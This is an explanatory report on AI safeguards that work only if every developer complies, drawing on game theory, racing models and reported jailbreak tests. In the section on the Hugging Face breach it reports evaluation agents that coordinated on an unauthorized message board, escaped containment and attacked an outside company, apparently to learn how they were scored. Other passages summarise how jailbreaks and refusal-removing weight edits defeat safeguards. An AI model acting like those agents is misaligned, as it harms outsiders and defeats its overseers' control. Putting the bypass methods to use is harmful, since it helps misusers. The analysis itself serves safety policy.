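# AI safeguards that depend on every developer complying

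## What does it mean for a safeguard to depend on every developer?

To protect the public, companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models teach them to refuse dangerous requests, test them before release, guard them against theft, and sometimes hold back a model whose risks they cannot yet control. Some of these safeguards work whatever other companies do, but others protect the public much less, and perhaps very little, unless every company able to build a comparable model adopts them too. Economists and game theorists studied this situation long before it came up in AI, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

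Suppose that five companies offer models able to help with a dangerous task, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, and all but one have trained their models to refuse. Anyone who wants the help can ask the remaining company's model and be roughly as well off as if no model refused. This assumes that the model is as good as the others and that the person knows about it. Real companies do differ in this way. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released some models without safeguards so that users could "test and refine moderation" themselves. It also predicts that developers' choices will vary more as their number grows, and that some permissive countries will remain even if others make safeguards compulsory.

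A developer is a company or laboratory that trains AI models, and a frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a trained refusal or a postponed training run. Developers increasingly stack several safeguards on one model, a strategy that the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls defence-in-depth, but these safeguards don't lower the risk from a competitor's model. A collective safeguard is one whose benefit to the public depends on how many developers apply it. The refusals in the five-company case are collective. A filter that stops a company's chatbot from giving customers bad medical advice is mostly not, because it makes those customers safer whatever other companies do.

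A defector is a developer that omits a safeguard the others apply, whether or not it ever promised to apply it. The term comes from game theory and does not imply a judgment of the company's character. A holdout is a defector that never agreed to the safeguard, while a secret defector agreed to it but secretly omits it. The other four companies can see a holdout and decide whether to continue without it. If the defection is secret, they keep applying a safeguard that has already failed and have no reason to look for a substitute.

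### Sums, best shots and weakest links

Safety from AI-assisted attacks is close to a public good, which *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) defines as something available to all that one party can use without leaving less for others. A company bears the whole cost of its safety measures but gets only part of the benefit, so markets will probably supply too little safety.

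How far the total falls short depends on how the separate contributions combine. Economists had traditionally added them up. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) considered two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the public gets only the smallest contribution, X = min(xᵢ), where xᵢ is what member i provides. Under the best-shot rule, it gets only the largest, X = max(xᵢ). Hal Varian illustrates all three rules with city walls in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. If a wall's strength depends on the combined work of its builders, their efforts add up. If the wall varies in height and attackers come over the lowest point, the least diligent builder determines how well it protects the city. If a city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest counts.

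AI has safeguards of each type. Reports of accidents and near-misses are additive, so a company that withholds its own makes the shared pool slightly smaller but leaves the other reports useful. Felstead (2025) lists sharing such reports among the ways laboratories could work together in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. For the best-shot type, Blomquist and colleagues suggest a breakthrough in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as specified. One team's success is enough if everyone else can copy it. A weakest-link safeguard is a collective safeguard that protects only as well as the least careful developer applies it. The refusals in the five-company case come close to this type, and so does security against misuse. Grey and Segerie (2025) observe in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that one company's strong measures give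 limited protection if its competitors deploy vulnerable systems that bad actors can exploit.

Hardly any real safeguard is a pure weakest-link case. The fifth company's model may be less capable than the other four, or its staff may notice what a customer is doing, and then each refusal by another company adds some safety. In such cases, the lowest contributions affect the result more than the highest ones but don't determine it alone. A safeguard can also change type over time. Inventing a better test for dangerous capabilities is a best-shot problem, while getting every developer to run it is much closer to a weakest-link problem.

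Hirshleifer's main result, which is surprising from an AI perspective, is that underprovision is considerably milder under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum, and worse under the best-shot rule. Everyone can hope that somebody else will make the effort under a best-shot rule, but nobody can rely on the others under a weakest-link rule, because anyone who lowers their own contribution lowers the total they receive. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this with human subjects and reported strong confirmation.

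In Varian's version, each party does best by matching the least careful of the others, up to the point where extra effort is no longer worth its cost to it. Any shared level of effort from zero up to a ceiling is therefore stable, and the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets that ceiling. Adding parties does no harm if they are all alike, but if their costs differ, each newcomer may have the highest costs so far, and reliability falls as the group grows.

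This is not quite as reassuring for AI as it sounds, because Hirshleifer's rule describes how contributions combine, not whether a party profits at the others' expense by contributing less. A builder who leaves his stretch of wall low saves some bricks but takes nothing from his neighbours, whereas a developer that skips two months of testing may launch first and take its competitors' customers.

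### The odds that everyone complies

Universal compliance may be hard to reach even among developers with good intentions. If ten developers each have a 95% chance of complying, independently of one another, the chance that all ten comply is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If each has a 90% chance, the chance that all ten comply is about 35%.

| Chance that each developer complies | 5 developers | 10 developers | 20 developers |
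|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The average chance that a developer complies can be a misleading guide to whether all of them will. If nine developers each have a 99% chance of complying and a tenth has a 50% chance, the average is 94%, but the chance that all ten comply is only 46%. Making the nine certain to comply would raise this only to 50%, so nearly all of the room for improvement lies with the tenth.

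The independence assumption is false because a new law, a public scandal, or the conduct of a single rival can influence all the developers at once. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) notes that OpenAI's safety rules call for an assessment of competitive dynamics, and interprets this as making the company more tolerant of deploying dangerous capabilities.

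This does not shift the 60% in an obvious direction. If the ten always acted together, each complying 95% of the time, then all of them would comply 95% of the time and none would in the remaining 5%. But if each developer complies with probability 0.95 as long as no one has yet failed to, and the first failure leads all the others to stop complying, the chance of full compliance is 60% again. When developers act independently, most of the other 40% consists of cases where only one fails to comply, whereas under imitation they all stop. These outcomes are equally bad for a pure weakest-link safeguard, but for the mixed safeguards that developers actually use, having everyone stop is a good deal worse.

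A safeguard that depends on every developer can fail even if none of them is selfish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider agents who care only about the common good, each of whom can take an action that affects them all. If each acts on its own judgment, someone will take the action more often than is optimal. For example, if ten developers each judge in good faith whether a model is safe to release without some safeguard, the most optimistic one decides the outcome, and its estimate is more likely than the others to be a mistake.

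### What a developer gains by leaving a safeguard out

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave the first full statement of the problem for AI companies. They argue that companies in other industries make safe products because customers, courts and regulators penalize carelessness. Drug companies, for example, are also in a hurry but generally do not race to the bottom on safety. These pressures seemed weaker to them in AI, because customers cannot judge how risky a complex model is, regulators can hardly do so either, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product.

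If companies are also competing, and coming first is worth more than coming second, one company can improve its expected place in the race by cutting safety work to move faster. That worsens everyone else's expected place, which gives the others a reason to cut as well. Once all of them have cut, they stand about where they would have stood anyway, but with riskier systems. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that defecting is in its own interest. Formal models of such races already existed. Felstead still relies on their definition six years later.

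The bare structure fits into a small table. Developers A and B each decide whether to apply a costly safeguard. The numbers are only illustrative, higher is better, and A's result comes first. In the prisoner's dilemma they look like this:

| | B complies | B omits |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A omits** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B applies the safeguard, developer A gets 4 by omitting it and 3 by applying it. If B omits it, A gets 1 by omitting it and 0 by applying it. A does better by omitting it whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both therefore omit it and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had applied it.

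The assurance game, or stag hunt, takes its second name from hunters who can bring down a stag only if all keep to their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone:

| | B complies | B omits |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A omits** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the reward for omitting the safeguard while the other developer complies has changed, from 4 to 2. Complying is now A's best choice if B complies, but omitting is still its best choice if B omits. A's decision therefore depends on what it expects B to do.

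Askell and colleagues put the condition generally. Let p be the probability, in A's estimation, that B complies. Write a for A's payoff when both comply, b when A complies alone, c when A omits alone, and d when neither complies. A should comply if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

With the prisoner's dilemma numbers, the inequality becomes 3p > 3p + 1, which no value of p satisfies. With the assurance numbers, it becomes 3p > p + 1, so A should comply if it thinks B is more likely than not to comply. The paper uses the inequality to identify five factors that favor cooperation: more trust (a higher p), a larger shared gain from complying together, a smaller loss from complying alone, a smaller gain from defecting alone, and a worse outcome when everyone defects.

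The assurance game is much more fragile with ten developers and a weakest-link safeguard. The payoffs are the same, but a developer benefits from complying only if all nine others comply, so it needs to believe the chance of that is above 50%. If it thinks each of the others is 95% likely to comply, the chance that all nine will is 63%, and complying is the better choice. At 90% each, the chance falls to 39%, and a developer that was willing to comply leaves the safeguard out. The threshold is about 93% each, so a modest loss of confidence can lead developers to abandon a safeguard they all wanted.

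The remedy depends on which of the two games the developers are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, forums, pledges and better information achieve nothing by themselves, because even a developer certain that its rival will comply gets 4 by omitting the safeguard and only 3 by complying. The payoffs have to change, through fines, liability or lost customers. A penalty of 2 for omitting the safeguard would be enough, because complying would then yield 3 rather than 2 if the rival complies, and 0 rather than −1 if it does not. In an assurance game, no penalty is necessary if developers can convince one another that they are complying, and openness to outside checks may be enough for that.

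Askell and colleagues add that every adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but only some that solve the stag hunt would solve the prisoner's dilemma. Mistaking a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt is therefore worse than the reverse. Assurances alone fail in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas penalties in a stag hunt are at worst unnecessary and expensive.

The type of penalty also matters. Varian finds that in weakest-link systems, it is not always adequate to make a party pay whenever the system fails, regardless of how careful that party was. A negligence rule works better, because a court sets a standard of due care and makes only those who fell short of it pay. The standard also shows everyone which of the many stable outcomes to aim for.

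It is harder to say which game AI developers are in, and the answer may change over time. Companies that interact repeatedly can punish betrayal and reward good conduct, and Askell and colleagues note that repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt. They also warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round, with no later chance to punish anyone. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), one developer's carelessness could devastate the entire industry, including that developer, which ought to make defection less tempting. But the same paper predicts a strong temptation to cut corners, because competitors would bear most of the losses.

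Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out partial compliance, companies that neglect safety without ever deciding to, and agreements too vague for anyone to say who has broken them. They also assume at least a moderate advantage for whoever comes first, which they concede may not exist. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a later review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, finds broad agreement that competition undermines precautions, and disagreement mainly over whether developers and states can make cooperation credible and enforceable. Much of that disagreement concerns two quantities in the inequality: how far developers can trust one another, and how much a company gains by being the only one to leave a safeguard out.

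## How does one developer's omission undo a safeguard, and how soon?

When one developer leaves out a safeguard, the harm to others depends on the safeguard and what it was meant to prevent. The omission can give misusers an alternative, put a capability permanently beyond anyone's control, make a shared signal unreliable, or injure people who had no dealings with the developer. Some of this harm is immediate, and some comes months later, which gives other people time to prepare.

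### Misusers move to the model that does not refuse

A developer that keeps its model on its own computers and offers access over the internet can train the model to refuse harmful requests, run filters (called classifiers) over the questions and answers, and close the accounts of people who keep making such requests. A misuser can still go to a competitor, so the result depends on how many misusers do.

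Suppose that five providers offer equally capable models and 1,000 people try to misuse them. Four providers block 95% of malicious attempts and the fifth blocks none. Of the 1,000 people, 700 pick a provider at random and give up if blocked, while the other 300 try every provider until one helps. If the 700 spread out evenly, 560 pick one of the four careful providers and 28 of them get through, while all 140 who pick the fifth succeed. All 300 persistent misusers also succeed, because the fifth provider helps anyone the others block. In total, 468 of the 1,000 people succeed.

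If the fifth provider also blocks 95%, only 35 of the 700 get through. A persistent misuser fails only if all five providers block the request. If each provider blocks requests independently of the others, the probability of that is 0.95^5, or about 77%, so about 68 of the 300 succeed. The total falls to about 103.

| Providers that block 95% | Successes among the 700 who try once | Successes among the 300 who try everyone | Total |
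|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 567 | 300 | 867 |
| 2 | 434 | 300 | 734 |
| 3 | 301 | 300 | 601 |
| 4 | 168 | 300 | 468 |
| 5 | 35 | 68 | 103 |

Partial compliance clearly helps, since four careful providers stop more than half of the attempts, 133 each. When the fifth joins, it stops another 365, and 232 of those come from the persistent misusers, whom the first four did not stop. Refusals are a pure weakest-link safeguard against people who shop around, because they work only if every provider refuses, but each additional careful provider stops more of the attempts by everyone else.

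The benefit therefore depends heavily on how many misusers are persistent. If nobody tried more than one provider, four careful providers would deliver 80% of the benefit of five. With 30% persistent they deliver 59%, and if every misuser tried every provider they would deliver nothing. Nobody knows the true share, and it probably differs by type of harm. Someone acting on impulse may well give up after one refusal, whereas an organized group has time to try other providers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, which means phrasing or presenting a request in a way that gets around a model's safeguards.

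The example could overstate or understate how often misusers succeed. If the same trick defeated either all five providers or none, a misuser would gain nothing by trying them all, and with five careful providers only 50 attempts would succeed rather than 103. But misusers can reword a request and send it again. A person with ten independent tries at a provider that blocks 95% of attempts has a 40% chance of getting through at least once, so careful providers may be less of an obstacle than the table implies.

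The number of successful attempts also depends on how capable the fifth provider's model is. If it were good enough for only half of the malicious projects, about 276 attempts would succeed rather than 468. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an assessment of the leading American companies as of August 2025, applies the same reasoning to the careful developer. It argues that such a developer only has to keep its model from giving misusers more help than they can already get from poorly guarded, published or stolen models. Google DeepMind went further in its safety rules, which AI Lab Watch quotes, and wrote that its safeguards would reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection. That is about right for persistent misusers with an equally good alternative, but too strong for other misusers.

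### How far safeguards differ between developers

Tests in 2025 and 2026 found some gaps about as large as the one between 95% and 0% in the example. The tests also found that even careful developers block less than they would like.

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, protection varied between companies but was improving. AISI's testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across many kinds of harmful request. Finding one took minutes in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. Several hours of work would deter a casual misuser but would probably not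 deter a determined one.

Not every frontier developer has reached that level. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, using combinations of simple, public techniques. They call the result an "inconsistent patchwork of protections" and attribute it partly to companies grading the seriousness of jailbreaks by their own unpublished standards. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper also reported a universal jailbreak to the developer xAI, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

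AI Lab Watch had found a similar spread two months earlier, when four companies were saying that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI published a reasonable outline of their filters and decent evidence that they worked. Google DeepMind published almost nothing about its filters. xAI claimed that its model complied with almost no harmful requests, but the model did not refuse direct questions about making a nerve agent. xAI may have meant its safeguards to be narrow.

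The widest differences are between closed models, which a developer keeps on its own computers, and open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) the developer publishes so that anyone can run or alter the model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, compared both kinds in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks. But when the request did not sound malicious, it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

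CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but used the American models through the companies' services, with their filters on. Z.ai's own service might have blocked more requests. The comparison was still the right one for measuring substitution, because someone who wants to misuse GLM-5.2 can also download it and run it themselves.

In a joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the safeguards on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, similarly failed to stop the model from attempting exploit development or offensive operations in a simulated network.

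The biggest measured contrast comes from Anthropic, an American competitor of Z.ai. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards of Z.ai's next model between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks never worked against Anthropic's own safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, and harder attacks might succeed against Claude. But CAISI and AISI have no such interest, and their findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 point the same way.

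Grades for overall safety practice also vary, from C+ to F across nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), but they cover much more than safeguards against misuse.

### Nobody can recall a published or stolen model

If the careless provider in the worked example installs filters tomorrow, the number of successes drops from 468 to 103 from then on. A developer that has published its weights does not have this option. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, explains why. A developer that keeps control of its model can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards when somebody finds a weakness, ban users, and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, people can copy them, share them, and run them on private machines where nobody can monitor their use.

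Refusals that the developer trained into the model remain when the weights are released, but they are easy to get around or remove. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but that asking again a few times was enough to make it comply. A more thorough method, called abliteration, alters the weights to suppress refusals. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic's researchers used it to weaken GLM-5.3's refusals, and that the model continued to perform most normal tasks. So even if Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse as reliably as Claude does, this would have protected the public mainly from people unable or unwilling to alter the model or get an altered copy.

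Kimi K3 shows how little time there can be to reconsider a release. Moonshot released the model as an online service on 16 July 2026 and announced that the weights would follow by 27 July. The two government institutes published their findings on 23 July, four days before that deadline. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a small and poorly defended company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot has since released the weights. If a later test finds something worse in Kimi K3, Moonshot can publish a safer successor but cannot withdraw the original.

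Not every open-weight release is a mistake. AISI also notes that users can run such models without sending their data to anyone, adapt them to special tasks, and rely on them not to change or disappear, and that some safety research is only possible with access to the weights. The damage a release does depends on what the model can do when its developer publishes it. A release that adds nothing to what misusers already have does little damage, even if it lacks safeguards.

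Theft, though not a developer's choice, has the same effect as publication if the thief sells the weights, posts them online, or stores them carelessly. Theft is also a weakest-link problem among all developers with comparable models. Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of losing their weights in a given year and a fifth has a 20% chance, all independent. The chance of at least one theft is 23%. Making theft impossible at the first four lowers it only to 20%, while reducing the fifth developer's risk to 1% lowers it to about 5%.

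Security varied among developers in August 2025. AI Lab Watch rated them on a scale where level 3 seemed adequate for the models of the time and level 5 was necessary against states. Anthropic claimed to be safe from organized criminals, which would be adequate if true, but it excluded many of its own insiders from that claim. Google DeepMind said it had reached level 2. OpenAI gave no details but seemed to be slightly above level 2. xAI's claim to be safe from motivated non-state thieves was very implausible. These were largely judgments about the companies' own statements, and security may have improved since. But only Anthropic said it wanted to be protected against states, and it did not seem to be on track.

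### One unmarked generator weakens a shared signal

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator adds to the images, sound or text it produces so that a detector can recognize them later. A mark is strong evidence that a picture came from an AI system. If every capable generator adds one, the absence of a mark is also evidence that the picture did not come from AI. That second inference is fragile because a generator that leaves the mark out could have made the picture.

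Suppose a newspaper checks 50 real and 50 AI-generated pictures for an AI mark, using a detector that never makes a mistake. If every generator marks its output, every unmarked picture is real. If one generator, which produced 10 of the AI-generated pictures, omits the mark, the newspaper finds 60 unmarked pictures, of which 10, or 17%, are AI-generated. A missing mark is then still useful evidence that a picture is real, but it no longer proves it.

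But people who want to deceive the newspaper can choose their generator. If they know which one adds no mark, perhaps 45 of the 50 artificial pictures will come from it. The newspaper then finds 95 unmarked pictures, of which 45 (47%) are artificial, hardly different from the 50% it would have assumed without a detector. The other developers still mark their output, so the five marked pictures are easy to identify, but they are probably not the ones the newspaper was worried about.

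This resembles misusers switching to a model that does not refuse, but with an added harm. A refusal that fails to stop someone leaves everyone else where they were, whereas people who have learned to trust unmarked pictures may be worse off than if the marks had never been introduced. They would be most misled if a developer secretly left out the marks.

Developers differ on watermarking. The Future of Life Institute compares companies on it, among other things, and singles out Google DeepMind for strong protection. Open-weight generators add a further difficulty, since anyone who runs one privately can try to remove the step that adds the watermark.

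### Direct harm to outsiders: the Hugging Face breach

In the cases so far, someone wants to do harm and one developer's omission makes it easier. An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself, can also harm outsiders without any human intending it. Developers try to prevent this by containing their agents, for example by cutting off their internet access during tests.

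OpenAI's containment failed in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation in which many agents were supposed to work in isolation. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from this evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers and researchers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation scored them.

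Hugging Face, the injured party, was an outside company, so it could not have protected itself by choosing a more careful supplier, as a customer might. It would have suffered the same breach even if every other developer had contained its agents perfectly. OpenAI published safety rules and meant to keep the agents isolated, so it was not a holdout in the ordinary sense, but a failed precaution harms outsiders as much as one the developer chose to omit.

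Even so, containment usually isn't a weakest-link safeguard, because each developer's incidents add to the total. Suppose that five developers each have a 10% chance per year of an incident like this one, for an average of 0.5 incidents a year. If four of them cut their chance to 1%, the average falls to 0.14, and if the fifth does so as well, it falls to 0.05. The four careful developers thus achieve 80% of the possible reduction, and containing their agents doesn't cause those agents to move to the fifth developer.

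The exception is an incident so serious that a single one could do irreversible damage worldwide. If such an incident is possible, containment is close to a weakest-link safeguard. AI Lab Watch is particularly worried about a future model with badly wrong goals breaking into its developer's own data center while the company is still using it internally. The Hugging Face breach was far less serious, but it shows that agents from a well-resourced developer can get out of a test and attack a real company.

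The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the breach, which complicates the argument about open weights. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, arguing that a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can deploy a new model during an attack and most hospitals presumably do not.

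### How long the others have

An omission does less damage if the developer that makes it is behind the others in capability. When careful developers reach a dangerous capability first, they can apply safeguards to it and let other people prepare before a less careful developer catches up. This lag is hard to measure directly, but several organizations have measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. That gap only approximates the lag, because a closed model can have poor safeguards too.

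Most estimates put open-weight models three to eight months behind the leading models in general capability. *Open-weight models*, by the research organization Epoch AI, put the average lag at around three months in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, a difference of 8 points on its index of overall capability, or about as much as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave a range of four to eight months, based on other organizations' data. The news site Signal and Syntax reports that CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026. CAISI's own assessment of GLM-5.2 implies a lag of about six months, since the model was about as capable overall as one that OpenAI had released the previous December.

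The figures for cyber capability are similar. In July 2026 AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tests of particular skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On simulated multi-step attacks, it only matched a model almost seven months older, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. AISI also warns against applying these results to other capabilities. Lyptus Research estimated the lag at 5.7 months using a different set of 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

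The latest estimate of the gap, published by Epoch AI on 16 October 2026, is six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. That is at the upper end of AISI's range from July, so it's not clear that the gap is still narrowing. But the two organizations use different tests, and the choice of test affects the result considerably. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about four months later, in August. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on one exploit-building benchmark, with 50 successes in 410 attempts to Mythos Preview's 56.

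*How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap between open-weight and closed models by almost a factor of two. If this is right, a four-month lag on public tests would be closer to eight months. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are somewhat consistent with this. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on a software-engineering test that CAISI had built itself, the model was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. However, *How far behind are open models* notes that private tests may exaggerate the gap if the outside companies that host the open-weight models run them badly.

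A defender wants to know when the first poorly guarded model will be able to do a particular dangerous task, and that can be well before or after the average date across many tasks.

The lag is valuable only if defenders use it. Anthropic gave a selected group of defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues say the group found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Somebody must then write a fix for each flaw, and users must install it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, when the fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so the time users take to update must be subtracted from the lag. A lag of six months may be enough for a browser that updates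 itself, but it is probably too short for hospital equipment, and it hardly matters for defences against biological attack that take years to build.

If the leading developer omits the safeguard, there is no lag. Tests from December 2026 give some idea of what misusers could then do on the day of release. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI gave OpenAI's models a simulated company network with serious defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of their target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, and no human security team defended the network, so the results do not mean that the models could break into any well-run organization. But they do show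 that models can go from always failing a task to always completing it between two generations. If the leader released the new generation unprotected, defenders would have had no earlier model of similar strength to help them find their own weaknesses.

A lagging developer can become a leading one overnight by stealing a more advanced model. AI Lab Watch argues that a developer whose most advanced models are easy to steal cannot put safety first without risking that a rival overtakes it. One purpose of security is therefore to protect the lead time that the other safeguards rely on.

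The same holds for pacing, which means slowing the development of more capable models so that safety work can keep up. If the leaders stop and a holdout four months behind continues at its old speed, it catches up in about four months. A pause shorter than that can work without the holdout, while a longer one gives up the lead. The holdout might also slow down if it had been learning from the leaders' models, but figures from a period when the leaders never stopped can't show whether it would. If the holdout is the leader, a pause by everyone else doesn't delay the most capable models and mostly increases the leader's advantage. The leading companies seem well aware of this. The Future of Life Institute notes that their recent statements in favor of a pause are all conditional on others stopping at the same time.

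### What remains when one developer defects

The table below compares six safeguards when all capable developers but one apply them. One is training-data filtering, in which a developer removes dangerous material, such as detailed work on pathogens, before training. If a defector keeps that material in, misusers can turn to its model, just as they can when a defector omits refusals. But a filtered model should still be less dangerous than an unfiltered one if its weights leak, because suppressing refusals cannot restore knowledge the model never had. Somebody with the weights and the right data could still try to teach it. The entries are rough judgments that assume the defector's model is about as capable as the others, except where they mention its position.

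| Safeguard | What one defector changes | How much of the benefit survives |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse refusals and filters | Persistent misusers move to its model | About 59% in the worked example, and almost none against people who try every provider |
| Training-data filtering | Its model supplies the knowledge that the others lack | Similar to refusals, plus some protection if a filtered model's weights leak |
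| Weight security | Thieves take the least protected model | Some while no theft has happened, and little after a thief spreads the weights |
| Watermarking | Deceivers use its unmarked generator | Marks still identify marked content, but a missing mark is weak evidence |
| Containment of agents | Its agents can harm outsiders | Most of it, unless a single incident could be a worldwide disaster |
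| Pacing | It keeps developing more capable models | A delay of up to its lag if it is behind, and almost none if it leads |

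## Why would a developer omit a safeguard it wants everyone to have?

Some developers say they would like a safeguard to apply to everyone but are unwilling to apply it alone. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Hassabis answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination should be so difficult. Formal models provide several explanations, only some of which involve a developer that puts its own profit first.

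### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which imagines n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so each unit of safety reduces its progress by one unit. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, which ends the race. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the precautions the other teams took.

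A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if any team causes a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leading team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. It would then expect a payoff of almost s − Δ, whereas staying behind gives it s(1 − e). It prefers to stay behind as long as

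s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. This is the highest level it can choose without letting the second team overtake it, and a lower level would endanger its own project for no benefit.

If the lead is 0.2, the enmity is 0.5 and both teams take every precaution, the leader wins and gets 1, and the second team gets 0.5. But the second team could cut its safety to just under 0.8, overtake the leader, and expect almost 0.8. The leader would then have to cut slightly to get back in front, and the two would keep cutting in turn until the leader's safety reached 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. To win at that point, the second team would have to cut its safety below 0.2, which would leave it with less than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it expects from losing. The leader therefore builds an AI with a 60% chance of disaster.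 The teams expect 0.4 and 0.2, instead of the 1 and 0.5 they would have got with full precautions.

With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can maintain full safety. A lead of 0.5 would also allow full safety at the original enmity, so a developer well ahead of its rivals has much less reason to reduce safety than one that is barely ahead.

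### More teams and more information

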